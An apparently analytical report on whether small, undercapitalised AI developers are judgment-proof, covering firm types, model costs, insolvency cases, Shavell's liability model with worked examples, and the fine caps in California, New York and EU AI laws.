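# Deterring harm from small and undercapitalised developers of capable AI models

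## Who the small developers are and why they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause

A person or company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages or fines that a court could order it to pay. This undercuts a common argument for liability, that people who must pay for the harm they cause will take care to avoid it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be careful.

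Small AI companies can easily end up unable to pay for the harm they cause. The harm they can do depends on how capable their model is and how many people it reaches, but the amount they can pay depends mostly on their assets. If a firm with $3 million of assets caused $100 million of harm, at least $97 million of the loss would fall on the victims or on whoever helps them.

### Four kinds of small developer

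"Developer" is a loose term here, since most of these firms have never trained a model from scratch. The cheapest way to enter the business is to build a product on another company's model. The firm's software adds its own instructions and documents to each customer's question, sends everything to the model through a paid interface, and passes back the answer. The firm never holds the model. The company that does is the firm's upstream supplier and can close its account. The term "upstream supplier" also covers whoever provides the firm's computing power or hosting.

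Other firms start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. They fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as old contracts or patient letters, to change what it does. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, even when the developer does not intend this. Once a firm has the weights on its own machines, the original maker cannot cut off access by closing the firm's account.

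A few start-ups train their own models. Thinking Machines released one in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training. Thinking Machines is much better funded than most start-ups, and training a model requires a lot of money. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the average cost of the final training run for a "notable" model between 2022 and 2025 at around $18 million. Experiments and data preparation can double the computing bill.

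The last kind of firm runs AI agents for clients, who buy finished work instead of software. An agent is a model with access to tools such as email or a client's files, which carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Alongside its contract software, the legal start-up Robin AI had a similar business, a managed services team of about 70 people, which the legal services firm Scissero took over, according to Artificial Lawyer's *The Scissero-Robin AI Deal + Mathias Strasser Interview* (2025). An agent can cause harm directly, for instance by sending the wrong file to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot's bad answer causes harm only if somebody relies on it.

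Many firms belong to more than one of these groups. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both.

### How capable models reach small firms

A firm that buys access through an interface can use a leading model on the day it goes on sale. Comparable open-weight models arrive later, and estimates of the delay vary a good deal. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examined the best open-weight models as of December 3, 2026. A publicly available closed model had first matched the top open-weight model's score 93 days earlier, and the top American open-weight model's score 177 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that one prominent Chinese model, DeepSeek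 V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably more accurate. In designing a remedy, the lag on dangerous skills matters more than the average lag. For computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that in the same month an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

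So the delay is between three and ten months, which gives a regulator some warning of what small firms will soon have, but little time to pass a law.

Money is hardly a barrier for firms that adapt models. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, charged for fine-tuning by the token (a word or part of a word) in late November 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. Training three times on ten million tokens of legal documents, about seven million words, would cost a firm $31.50 for a mid-sized model with 27 billion parameters, $450 for Kimi K2.6, and $1,200 for GLM-5.2, one of the most expensive models on the list. Anyone can sign up for this sort of service. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a rival product, dropped its waiting list and lets users fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters.

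Running a model is also cheap at first. Together AI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model at the top of Raschka's open-weight ranking. At those prices, answering a customer's question with 5,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer costs about two cents, or $2,000 for a hundred thousand answers, and more if the model reasons at length first.

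A firm that wants to run the largest models on its own hardware has different costs. imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* tested models on 64 real coding tasks, using various set-ups. The biggest open-weight model matched the frontier model, which solved 40, but it needed a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A smaller model that fits on one chip solved about a third of the tasks. At Together AI's on-demand rate of $9.29 per chip per hour, eight B200s cost about $54,000 a month. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers also complained of high infrastructure or compute costs, and open models reached production less often than closed ones. These obstacles slow small firms down but do little to stop a firm that rents everything.

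### What the firm owns and what a claimant gets

A small AI firm that rents everything may own little that someone who sues it could collect. Its cash is mostly investors' money that it will soon spend, and its computing power belongs to someone else. Its staff, who may be its most valuable resource, can resign, and its code loses much of its value when the people who understand it leave. If the firm fine-tuned an open-weight model, most of that model is free to everyone, and if it trained a model and published the weights, it has given away what cost the most to make.

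Nearly all such firms are companies with limited liability, so their owners can lose what they invested but, with some exceptions, not their other assets. When a company cannot pay its debts, it usually enters some form of bankruptcy. An administrator or trustee takes control, sells the company's assets and distributes the proceeds, along with any cash, in an order set by law. Broadly, lenders with security over the assets and the costs of the process come first, and ordinary creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. Someone awarded damages is normally an ordinary creditor.

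An insolvency process ends once the company's assets are gone, even if debts remain unpaid. PwC's *Humn.ai Limited* outlines one case. In December 2023, administrators took over Humn.ai, a London firm that used live driving data to price fleet insurance. They converted its assets into cash, paid creditors what was available, and closed the case two years later with nothing left in the account.

LawBite's collapse shows how little a failed company can have left to pay its creditors. It sold legal help online to small businesses from 2014, before the present generation of AI, and collapsed owing £5.8 million to 33 creditors. The Law Gazette reported that after 20 months the administrators had found £25,028 in cash and interest, office furniture and computers worth £500, and a worthless lease. That comes to less than half a penny for each pound of debt, before the administrators' costs. They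 hoped mainly to sell the software, which had cost millions to build, but nobody had made an offer for it. Former employees may also have used the company's intellectual property to set up a similar website.

Even when a failed firm has assets, ordinary creditors may receive nothing. Roberts Jackson, a conventional law firm in the north-west of England, had £3.4 million when it failed. It owed its bank £4.25 million and private equity investors £22.5 million. The Law Gazette reported that its unsecured creditors, who claimed about £13.8 million, stood to get nothing.

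Robin AI, a less extreme case, shows that whether a start-up is judgment-proof depends on the date as well as the firm. It had raised at least $61.5 million by late 2024, and Legal IT Insider's *Scissero’s acquisition of Robin AI* gives its recurring revenue as $10 million a year. But it also made heavy losses for three years, failed to raise more money and went up for a distressed sale in October 2025. Besides the team that went to Scissero, at least 18 former employees, including the former chief technology officer, went to Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026). A claimant who won damages just after the 2024 funding round might have collected a large sum, but one who won a year later would have had far worse prospects. This timing matters because harm often comes to light long after a developer's money has gone.

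### Start-ups that sell AI legal services

AI legal advice illustrates the problem well because it is cheap, has many customers and can lose someone a case if it is wrong. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, written for a 2024 workshop, describe many of the providers as early-stage companies with little money that can serve thousands of users at low cost. They argue that if the system makes a systematic error, the provider's assets may not cover even a fraction of the damage. They include no balance sheets to support this, but LawBite's accounts make it plausible.

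Systematic errors matter most here because they can harm many users. A tired solicitor who misses a deadline loses one case, but software that miscounts the days to a deadline will miscount them for everybody. Amir and colleagues use the example of a $5,000 small claim that a court dismisses because of an AI error. If the same error causes 2,000 users to lose claims of that size, the loss is $10 million.

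These services also help people. Amir and colleagues imagine a traveller, Joe, with a $50 claim against an airline for a cancelled flight. A lawyer would cost $500, so Joe has little reason to sue and will settle for less than the claim is worth. With a $10 AI adviser, Joe can press the claim even if the advice is sometimes poor, unless a court penalises Joe for citing cases the software invented. A remedy that simply closed such firms would in practice leave Joe with no legal help.

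Customers who suffer a loss have trouble recovering it even if the provider has the assets to pay. Many providers' terms of service disclaim liability and label the product "legal information" or "self-help". Proving what went wrong inside an opaque system requires expensive experts, and the customers who need to sue are often people who used the product because they could not afford a lawyer.

A further difficulty is harm to third parties, people who are neither the firm nor its customers. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, which someone else then has to answer. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI. It alleges that a woman who had already settled with it used ChatGPT to reopen the dispute and produce more than 60 filings, one of them with an invented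 citation. The insurer had not agreed to any terms of service, so no waiver blocks its claim, and OpenAI has the money to pay. If the chatbot had come from a firm like LawBite, the insurer could have won its whole case and collected almost nothing.

Customers can take their business elsewhere, which gives a firm some reason to be careful regardless of its assets. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this market pressure reinforces liability when a product injures its buyers but is too weak when it injures other people. In legal services, the pressure may be weak even when the victims are buyers. Amir and colleagues point out that most users get adequate advice, which hides the failures, and that people without legal training cannot tell good advice from bad.

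### Care, fault and the decision to operate

In accident law, expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If there is a 2% chance each year that a faulty update will cause the $10 million loss above, the expected harm is $200,000 a year. Care is what a firm spends or does to make harm less likely or smaller, such as paying a lawyer to test each update on old cases. If the tests cost $50,000 a year and halve the chance of the error, they reduce expected harm by $100,000 a year and are worth buying. But a firm with only $500,000 to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just $5,000 a year.

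Developers must also decide whether to operate at all. Some services cause so much expected harm, even with every sensible precaution, that nobody should offer them. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility may skimp on safety, and it may also build a plant that it would not have built if it had to pay for the whole loss. A start-up that could sell an agent with access to its clients' bank accounts likewise has to decide whether to sell it and how much to spend on making it safe.

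Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays for harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives a firm with few assets a stronger reason to take care, because enough care removes the threat of a payout altogether, while under strict liability it only makes a payout less likely. But a firm with very few assets will still be careless under negligence, because it has so little to lose.

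Negligence also has little effect on a firm's decision to operate. A careful firm pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it has no reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to enter the business. The rule works only if a court can tell what the firm did and what it should have done, which Amir and colleagues think victims of AI systems will struggle to show. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove fault, but they must still prove that the system caused their loss. Strict liability also makes the firm consider all the harm it causes up to the limit of its assets, but neither rule works beyond that limit.

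When a defendant can afford to pay damages, they both deter harm and compensate the victim. The firm takes care because it expects to have to pay, and the victim receives the money. When the firm is poor, a measure can achieve one of these aims without the other. A public fund that paid all 2,000 litigants in full would compensate them but leave the start-up as careless as before. A penalty that frightened the founders into testing every update would not help a litigant whose case had already failed.

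## Working out how far the firm's incentives fall short

Anyone designing a remedy needs to know how much care a firm should take, how much it will take if left alone, and what the difference costs. Economists usually work this out with Shavell's 1986 model. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty is finding realistic numbers for it.

### Shavell's model

The model has five quantities:

- x is what the firm spends on care in a year.
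- p(x) is the probability that it causes the harm that year. This falls as x rises, but each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before.
- h is the size of the harm.
- y is the value of the firm's assets.
- g is what the firm gains from a year of operating, before it pays for care or damages.

The risk costs society x + p(x)h, the money spent on care plus the expected harm. To minimise this sum, the firm should spend another dollar on care as long as doing so removes more than a dollar of expected harm. Shavell calls the resulting level of care x*. The firm should operate only if g is at least x* + p(x*)h. Any benefit customers get beyond what they pay, such as Joe's from the airline claim, also belongs in g.

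Under strict liability, a firm that causes the harm owes h, but it can pay only y if y is smaller. It therefore minimises x + p(x)min(y, h). Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proved that when y is below h, the firm takes too little care, because it spends another dollar on care only if that lowers p(x)y by at least a dollar. It may also operate when it shouldn't, because it compares its gain with x + p(x)y, although the cost to society is x + p(x)h. The fewer assets the firm has, the less care it takes, and if it has few enough it takes none.

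To simplify, Shavell assumes that the firm treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $10,000. He also assumes that every accident does the same amount of harm, and that victims always sue and win. In his model, spending on care doesn't reduce the assets a court can seize, and the year's gains don't add to them.

### The running example

The running example is a firm with $3 million of assets that could cause $100 million of harm to third parties. The probability of that harm is 2% a year if the firm takes no care, or 0.5% if it spends $0.4 million a year on care. The firm gains $1.2 million a year from operating.

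| Per year | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from operating | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost of care | $0 | $0.4 million |
| Expected harm | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| **Net result for society** | **–$0.8 million** | **+$0.3 million** |
| Firm's own expected loss | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| **Net result for the firm** | **+$1.14 million** | **+$0.785 million** |

Care costs $0.4 million and removes $1.5 million of expected harm, so the firm ought to take it. But the firm can pay for only 3% of the harm, so care reduces its expected losses by only $45,000. It therefore takes no care, and society loses $0.8 million a year instead of gaining $0.3 million.

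A remedy for this firm could be worth at most the difference of $1.1 million a year. A remedy that costs more than that to run, counting the regulator's time and the firm's paperwork, does more harm than good. Closing the firm would recover $0.8 million of the $1.1 million.

The firm would need about $26.7 million at stake to take care willingly, since 1.5% of that is $0.4 million, the annual cost of care. Care is also worth its cost only if the potential harm is at least $26.7 million. A firm with $3 million behaves as if it could do at most $3 million of harm, in which case spending $0.4 million a year on prevention would be a waste.

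The firm needs much less than $100 million at stake because the care in the example costs far less than the expected harm it prevents. If the care cost $0.6 million a year, it would still be worth buying, but the firm would need $40 million at stake to buy it. In Shavell's model, firms can buy care in very small amounts, and the last dollar worth spending prevents barely more than a dollar of expected harm. A firm with anything less than the full harm at stake will therefore spend somewhat too little on care.

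The liability rule also changes the figure. Under negligence, a careful firm isn't liable, so taking care removes the whole 2% risk of a payout rather than 1.5 percentage points of it. The firm would then need $20 million at stake, as long as the court could tell whether it had taken care. Under strict liability, if victims sued and won only half the time, the firm would need about $53 million.

This firm should stay in business as long as it takes care. If a firm with the same risks gained only $0.5 million a year, it should not operate, because even with care it would cost society $0.9 million. It would operate anyway, without taking care, because its own expected loss would be only $60,000.

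### Estimating the harm

The numbers in the example are invented. For a real firm, the designer has to estimate them. The best available records cover security incidents such as data thefts and ransomware attacks. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from public sources such as company filings and lawsuits. Between 2008 and 2024, the median loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million, and the cost of more extreme incidents reached $32 million.

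Insurance claims suggest lower figures. RSM's *The cost of a data breach* (2026) summarises NetDiligence's study of over 10,300 claims for incidents between 2021 and 2025. The average incident cost $519,000 in financial services, the most expensive industry. These figures are probably lower because insurers hear about many small incidents that never become public.

Larger victims tend to suffer much larger losses. Companies with at least $2 billion in revenue made 3% of the claims but accounted for 56% of the costs. In the previous edition, NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 24% of large companies' claims were for $5 million or more, compared with 0.7% of smaller companies' claims. A start-up with one very large client could therefore do more damage than one with dozens of small clients.

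These figures are seriously limited because they record what an incident cost the organisation that suffered it, whereas a remedy for small developers has to deal with the harm a developer does to other people. One way to estimate that harm is to multiply the loss per victim by the number of victims a single fault could reach. If a start-up's agent exposed the files of all its clients at once and each lost $3 million, roughly the Cyentia median, the total would reach $100 million with 34 clients. At NetDiligence's average for financial services, it would take about 190. Whoever designs the remedy should therefore ask how many clients depend on the same model, update or password, a question the firm can easily answer.

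The probability is harder to estimate. Cyentia Institute puts a typical firm's chance of at least one incident in a year at 9.3%, up from 2.5% in 2008, but that covers incidents of every size. If 0.7% of them cost $5 million or more, the same share as among the smaller companies' insurance claims, the chance of one that large would be about 0.07% a year. This estimate is very rough because the two datasets count different things, but it is far below 2%. The firm in the running example is doing something much more dangerous than most start-ups do.

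The recommendation can change with the probability of harm. If both probabilities in the example were a tenth as large, care would reduce expected harm by only $150,000 a year, and the firm would be right not to spend $400,000 on it. A regulator that imposed the same precautions on every small developer would waste money on most of them.

AI accidents have a shorter history, which may be misleading. In December 2025, Trout described them as probably frequent but small, such as chatbots inventing company policies, and attributed this to businesses being slow to use unreliable models where the stakes were high. If that is right, losses will grow as businesses trust AI with more important work, and estimates based on past losses will be too low. For rare, large harms, it may be better to start from a scenario. In one of Trout's, a coding agent introduces a bug into a widely used technology platform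 and causes shutdowns at many companies. The designer can then estimate how many companies would stop work, for how long, and what a day's interruption would cost each one.

### Estimating the firm's assets

Trout also looked at which AI companies would be judgment-proof, using financial figures from around mid-2025. The test was whether a company could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Most start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Imbue had annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of less than $10 million, Mistral about $30 million, Cohere about $100 million and Scale AI about $900 million.

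Trout was less sure about the largest start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money if the disaster did not scare off their investors. xAI looked safer than its low revenue suggested, because Elon Musk was backing it and it had a very large supercomputer. However, Trout could not tell whether xAI owned the chips.

Figures like these go out of date quickly. According to Trout, OpenAI's revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company projected $13 billion for 2025. Anyone who repeats Trout's exercise should use current accounts.

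For small developers, a $100 million liability is a more useful test than $20 billion, which is far too high. But a firm's apparent ability to pay depends on which financial figure one uses. Imbue's annual revenue would have covered less than a tenth of a $100 million claim, though investors valued the company at about $1 billion. Neither figure measures what a victim could collect, because much of the revenue goes on salaries and computing, and the valuation is based on expected profits that a disaster could wipe out.

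A better estimate of y starts from the balance sheet. The designer adds up the firm's cash and what its other assets would fetch in a hurried sale, then subtracts secured debts and the likely costs of insolvency. Software should usually be valued at close to zero, as LawBite's collapse suggests. The estimate should cover what the firm will have when victims would collect, which may be years after the harm. A start-up with $3 million in cash that loses $100,000 a month will have $600,000 left in two years. If the founders expect victims to take that long to collect, the care in the running example is worth only $9,000 a year to them.

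### When a poor firm takes enough care, or too much

Shavell assumed that care takes effort but doesn't use up the firm's money. That assumption fits a driver paying attention to the road, but an AI firm's care is mostly spending on salaries, testing and computing. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that when care costs money, a firm that might go bankrupt can take too little care or too much.

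A firm that could not pay in full for the harm it causes can take too much care, because if an accident bankrupts it, victims would have claimed the money it spent on care anyway. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put the real cost to the firm of an extra dollar of care at 1 – p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the chance of an accident when the firm spends x on care. If that chance is 50%, the extra dollar really costs the firm 50 cents. They found that a firm with very few assets takes too little care, a richer firm may take too much, and a firm rich enough to pay in full takes the right amount.

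The discount is tiny when harm is unlikely. In the running example, it takes $2,000 off the $400,000 cost of care and reduces the amount the firm needs at stake from $26.7 million to $26.5 million. Beard's exception matters mainly for firms that cause harm often and can nearly pay for it. Shavell mentions another adjustment, for cases where a court could seize the firm's gains as well as its assets. Adding the year's $1.2 million in gains to the firm's $3 million in assets raises the value of care to the firm from $45,000 to $63,000, which is still far below the cost of care, so the firm takes none.

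*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) found that Beard's result holds only for care that makes an accident less likely. A firm that would go bankrupt anyway spends nothing on a measure that only makes the accident smaller. In the paper's example, a firm with assets of 100 has a 10% chance of causing an accident with harm of 120. If dropping a precaution doubles the harm to 240, expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10. If dropping a precaution doubles the probability instead, the firm's expected payment rises to 20.

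Suppose the firm in the running example could replace the usual care with an emergency shut-off that cost $0.1 million a year and limited the harm to $20 million. At a 2% risk, expected harm would fall from $2 million to $0.4 million, which is better value than the original care. But if the harm occurred, the firm would lose its $3 million with or without the shut-off, so the shut-off would save it nothing. The firm would gain from buying it only if it had more than $25 million of assets.

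A firm that can choose between the two kinds of care may even overspend on preventing accidents and do nothing to limit their size. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of radar, which prevents accidents at sea, and lifeboats, which make them less deadly. For an AI firm, the equivalent of lifeboats might be spending limits on agents, updates that go to a few clients first, or backups that let a client undo an agent's work. A regulator inspecting a poor firm should check these measures first, because the threat of damages gives the firm no reason to pay for them.

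### Customers and third parties

If the victims are customers, they can protect themselves by paying less or buying from someone else. *Minimum Asset Requirements* (Shavell, 2002) considers customers who know both how risky a firm is and how much it could pay in damages. They will pay less for the service to make up for the loss they expect to bear themselves, p(x)(h – y).

If all $100 million of harm in the running example fell on such customers, the firm would have to charge them $1.94 million a year less if it took no care, but only $485,000 less if it did. By taking care, the firm would earn an extra $1.455 million from customers and save $45,000 in expected damages. The total is $1.5 million, the full benefit of care to society, so the firm would take care however few assets it had.

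This can work even if only part of the harm falls on customers. The firm has $3 million at stake but needs $26.7 million. If about a quarter of the harm fell on well-informed customers, the lower prices they were willing to pay would make up the difference.

Most customers know much less than this. Shavell found that if customers can see a firm's assets but not its risk, they will assume that a poor firm is careless and buy from it only if the service is still worth having. This keeps the worst services off the market. But a careful firm can't charge more if nobody can tell that it is careful, so poor firms still take too little care.

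A firm can prove how much money it has more easily than how careful it is. Shavell expects firms with plenty of money to publish certified accounts, and customers to assume the worst about firms that don't. A bank that buys an AI agent can ask for such accounts, test results and the right to inspect the system, but someone with a $5,000 small claim is unlikely to do any of this.

A firm's reputation can make up for some of this missing information. But Trout, who reviewed the research, reports that reputation works less well when there are many competitors, as there are in services built on other companies' models.

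Third parties have no such protection. Nippon Life, for example, never chose to deal with ChatGPT and could not have bargained for a lower price. The designer should therefore separate the harm by type of victim when estimating the shortfall. Harm to third parties counts in full, as does harm to customers who can't judge the risk, at least for the firm's level of care. Harm to well-informed customers can mostly be left out.

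### Future profits and reputation

Trout argues that the basic model is too simple because it counts only the money a firm has now. Founders may also care about future profits, their reputations and what they are trying to build. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident.

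The calculation can also include future profits. If the owners of the firm in the running example value its future at ten times its yearly gain, bankruptcy would cost them $12 million on top of the $3 million. Care would then be worth $225,000 a year to them, which is five times as much as before but still too little to make them take it. They would have to value the firm's future at nearly $24 million, or about twenty times its yearly gain, for care to be worth paying for. These figures slightly overstate the owners' incentive to take care, because a firm that pays for care makes only $0.8 million a year.

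If investors value a start-up at $50 million, its founders have a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, even though victims could never collect that sum. The valuation may therefore be a good guide to how much care the founders will take, unless they could start again under another name and lose little.

The wish to survive can also make a firm less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm can fail because it has to pay damages or because its business does badly. If damages are the greater danger, the firm may take more care than it should. If poor business is the greater danger, it takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts, because spending money on care makes failure more likely. Trout also cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins.

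Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because they lose money and have to grow quickly to keep their investors. By the time Robin AI went up for sale in late 2025, it had very little future business left to lose. The danger is greatest in firms like this, which have little money now and little prospect of more.

Trout concludes that a lack of assets matters less at the leading AI companies than competition, overconfidence and the fact that rivals benefit from any safety research a company pays for. But this argument depends on how rich those companies are, and Trout expects insurers to be able to reduce the problems caused by a lack of assets at smaller ones. Trout also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of such problems.

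Overconfidence is a problem at small firms too, and giving them more to lose will not always solve it. Suppose the founders in the running example believe the risk is a tenth of its true size. Even if they had the full $100 million at stake, they would expect care to save them only $150,000 a year, so they would not spend $400,000 on it.

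## Setting fines and punishments when the firm cannot pay

When victims never find out who harmed them or never sue, the offender pays no damages, and fines are the traditional remedy. The standard formula for a fine goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. If an offence does harm h and the authorities catch the offender with probability q, the fine should be h/q. The expected fine is then q × h/q = h, the full harm.

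With q at 50%, the fine for the firm in the running example would be $200 million. If the firm could pay that much, it would expect to pay $2 million a year without care and $0.5 million with it, equal in each case to the expected harm it imposes on others. The formula is attractive because the regulator doesn't need to know what care costs or what the firm earns. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm can weigh those amounts itself when deciding whether to take care and whether to operate.

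The damages a firm pays to victims count towards the total it should pay. Suppose the harm is $100 million and the victims win full compensation half the time. The firm should then pay $200 million when it loses. Half of that is compensation, and the rest is a fine or punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish or deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence ordinarily requires punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Compensation would be enough to deter harm if victims always won and firms could always pay.

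The firm in the example has $3 million, so a $200 million fine deters it no more than a $3 million fine. With a 50% chance of punishment, taking care saves the firm an expected $22,500 a year under either fine. Punishing every offender would double that to $45,000, which is still far below the cost of care.

Becker's formula also suggests that catching few offenders and fining them heavily is a cheap way to enforce the law. In theory, a 5% chance of a $2 billion fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $200 million one, and it takes fewer investigators. At the limit, this argument leads to fines equal to an offender's entire wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, found that it does not hold when some offenders are much richer than others. The best fine is then generally below the wealth of the richest offenders and may be below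 the wealth of most. A small chance of a fine hardly deters people with little to lose, so the authorities have to catch offenders more often, and then they don't need such large fines to deter the rich.

### The caps in current AI laws

Legislators have set AI fines far below h/q. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, though it addresses catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage.

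*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the law as limiting penalties to $1 million for incidents on that scale. This is true of the law's own penalties, but a company owes those for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a misleading statement, or breaking its own safety framework, not for the harm itself. The law does not affect other legal remedies, so victims can still sue for the full loss.

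Lawmakers chose the low cap, cutting the maximum from $10 million as the bill moved through the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis. Schwarcz and Wolff quote the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, who called it "more focused on transparency" than an earlier bill that concentrated on liability. A $1 million fine may well persuade a company to publish a document, which costs little, but it adds almost nothing to the company's reasons to prevent a billion-dollar accident.

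The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California and punishes the same failures with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The original caps were $10 million and $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In both states, these penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small developers do not face them.

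The European Union's fines also apply to small firms. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* sets three tiers of fines, each with a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The Council of the European Union (2025) defines an SME as a firm with fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The firm in the running example, with $3 million of assets, would qualify unless it had 250 or more employees.

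The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, left this rule for SMEs unchanged. The amendments have been in force since July 27, 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex extends the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition, except when they break one of the Act's outright bans. It also postpones the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the middle tier of fines will apply to little until then.

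The table compares the caps with the harm each law addresses. The last column assumes an SME with a turnover of €5 million.

| Law and breach | Maximum fine | Harm the law addresses | Maximum for the small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: disclosure, reporting or framework duties | $1 million per violation | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None |
| RAISE Act: the same duties | $1 million, then $3 million | The same | None |
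| AI Act: banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Manipulation and other banned uses of AI | €350,000 |
| AI Act: duties of providers and users | €15 million or 3% | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | €150,000 |
| AI Act: misleading the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Dangers that regulators miss as a result | €50,000 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | Harm from general-purpose models, including on a large scale | €15 million |

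The leniency does not extend to start-ups that train their own general-purpose models (last row). Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine them up to €15 million even if 3% of their turnover is far less, although it must keep the fine proportionate.

Read literally, the lower limit for everyone else means that a start-up with no turnover in the previous year cannot be fined, however much investors' money it holds. The EU has a reason to be lenient with small firms, since a €15 million fine would close most of them, sometimes over a minor breach. But the limit for a firm with €5 million of turnover is far below what a firm with $3 million of assets could pay.

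If the fine were capped at $1 million and the firm in the running example were certain to pay it after causing the harm, taking care would save the firm an extra $15,000 a year. With a €150,000 cap, it would save €2,250. These savings disappear if the victims sue. They would claim $100 million, so the firm would lose all of its $3 million with or without the fine. Fines imposed for breaking a safety rule, before anyone is hurt, can deter the firm more because it still has money to pay them.

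### Whether fines take money from victims

When an insolvent firm owes both a fine and damages, the victims' share depends partly on how the law ranks the fine. In a US liquidation, section 726 of the Bankruptcy Code requires victims' compensation claims and other ordinary debts to be paid in full before any fines or punitive damages, except those that compensate for an actual financial loss. German insolvency law also ranks fines behind ordinary debts. In England, a regulator's fine on a company generally ranks equally with damages.

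Suppose the firm in the running example has its full $3 million to distribute and no creditors except the victims and the regulator. Under the US rule, the victims share $3 million whatever the size of the fine. If the fine ranked equally with the victims' claims, a $1 million fine would cost them about $30,000. The $200 million fine from Becker's formula would take $2 million of the $3 million and would deter the firm no more than a $3 million fine would.

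US reorganisations, in which the company usually keeps trading, have no fixed rule that fines are paid last. But a creditor who rejects the reorganisation plan must receive at least as much as they would in a liquidation, which gives victims similar protection.

Ranking victims ahead of the regulator in bankruptcy doesn't help them if the regulator has already collected its fine. If a firm with $3 million pays a $1 million fine and fails two years later, its victims have at most $2 million to share. A US bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments made in the 90 days before bankruptcy, but usually not older ones. Under the Digital Omnibus, fines from the EU's AI Office go into the EU's general budget. A legislature that wants to fine small firms without hurting their victims could let the regulator pass the fines on to the victims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission can do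 with penalties for defrauding investors.

### Punishing the people who run the firm

Personal penalties for founders are an obvious alternative, because founders can still earn money after their company fails, and personal bankruptcy in the US usually doesn't cancel fines owed to the government. In 2018, Britain let its privacy regulator fine directors up to £500,000 each for nuisance calls, because companies had gone into liquidation to avoid paying their fines.

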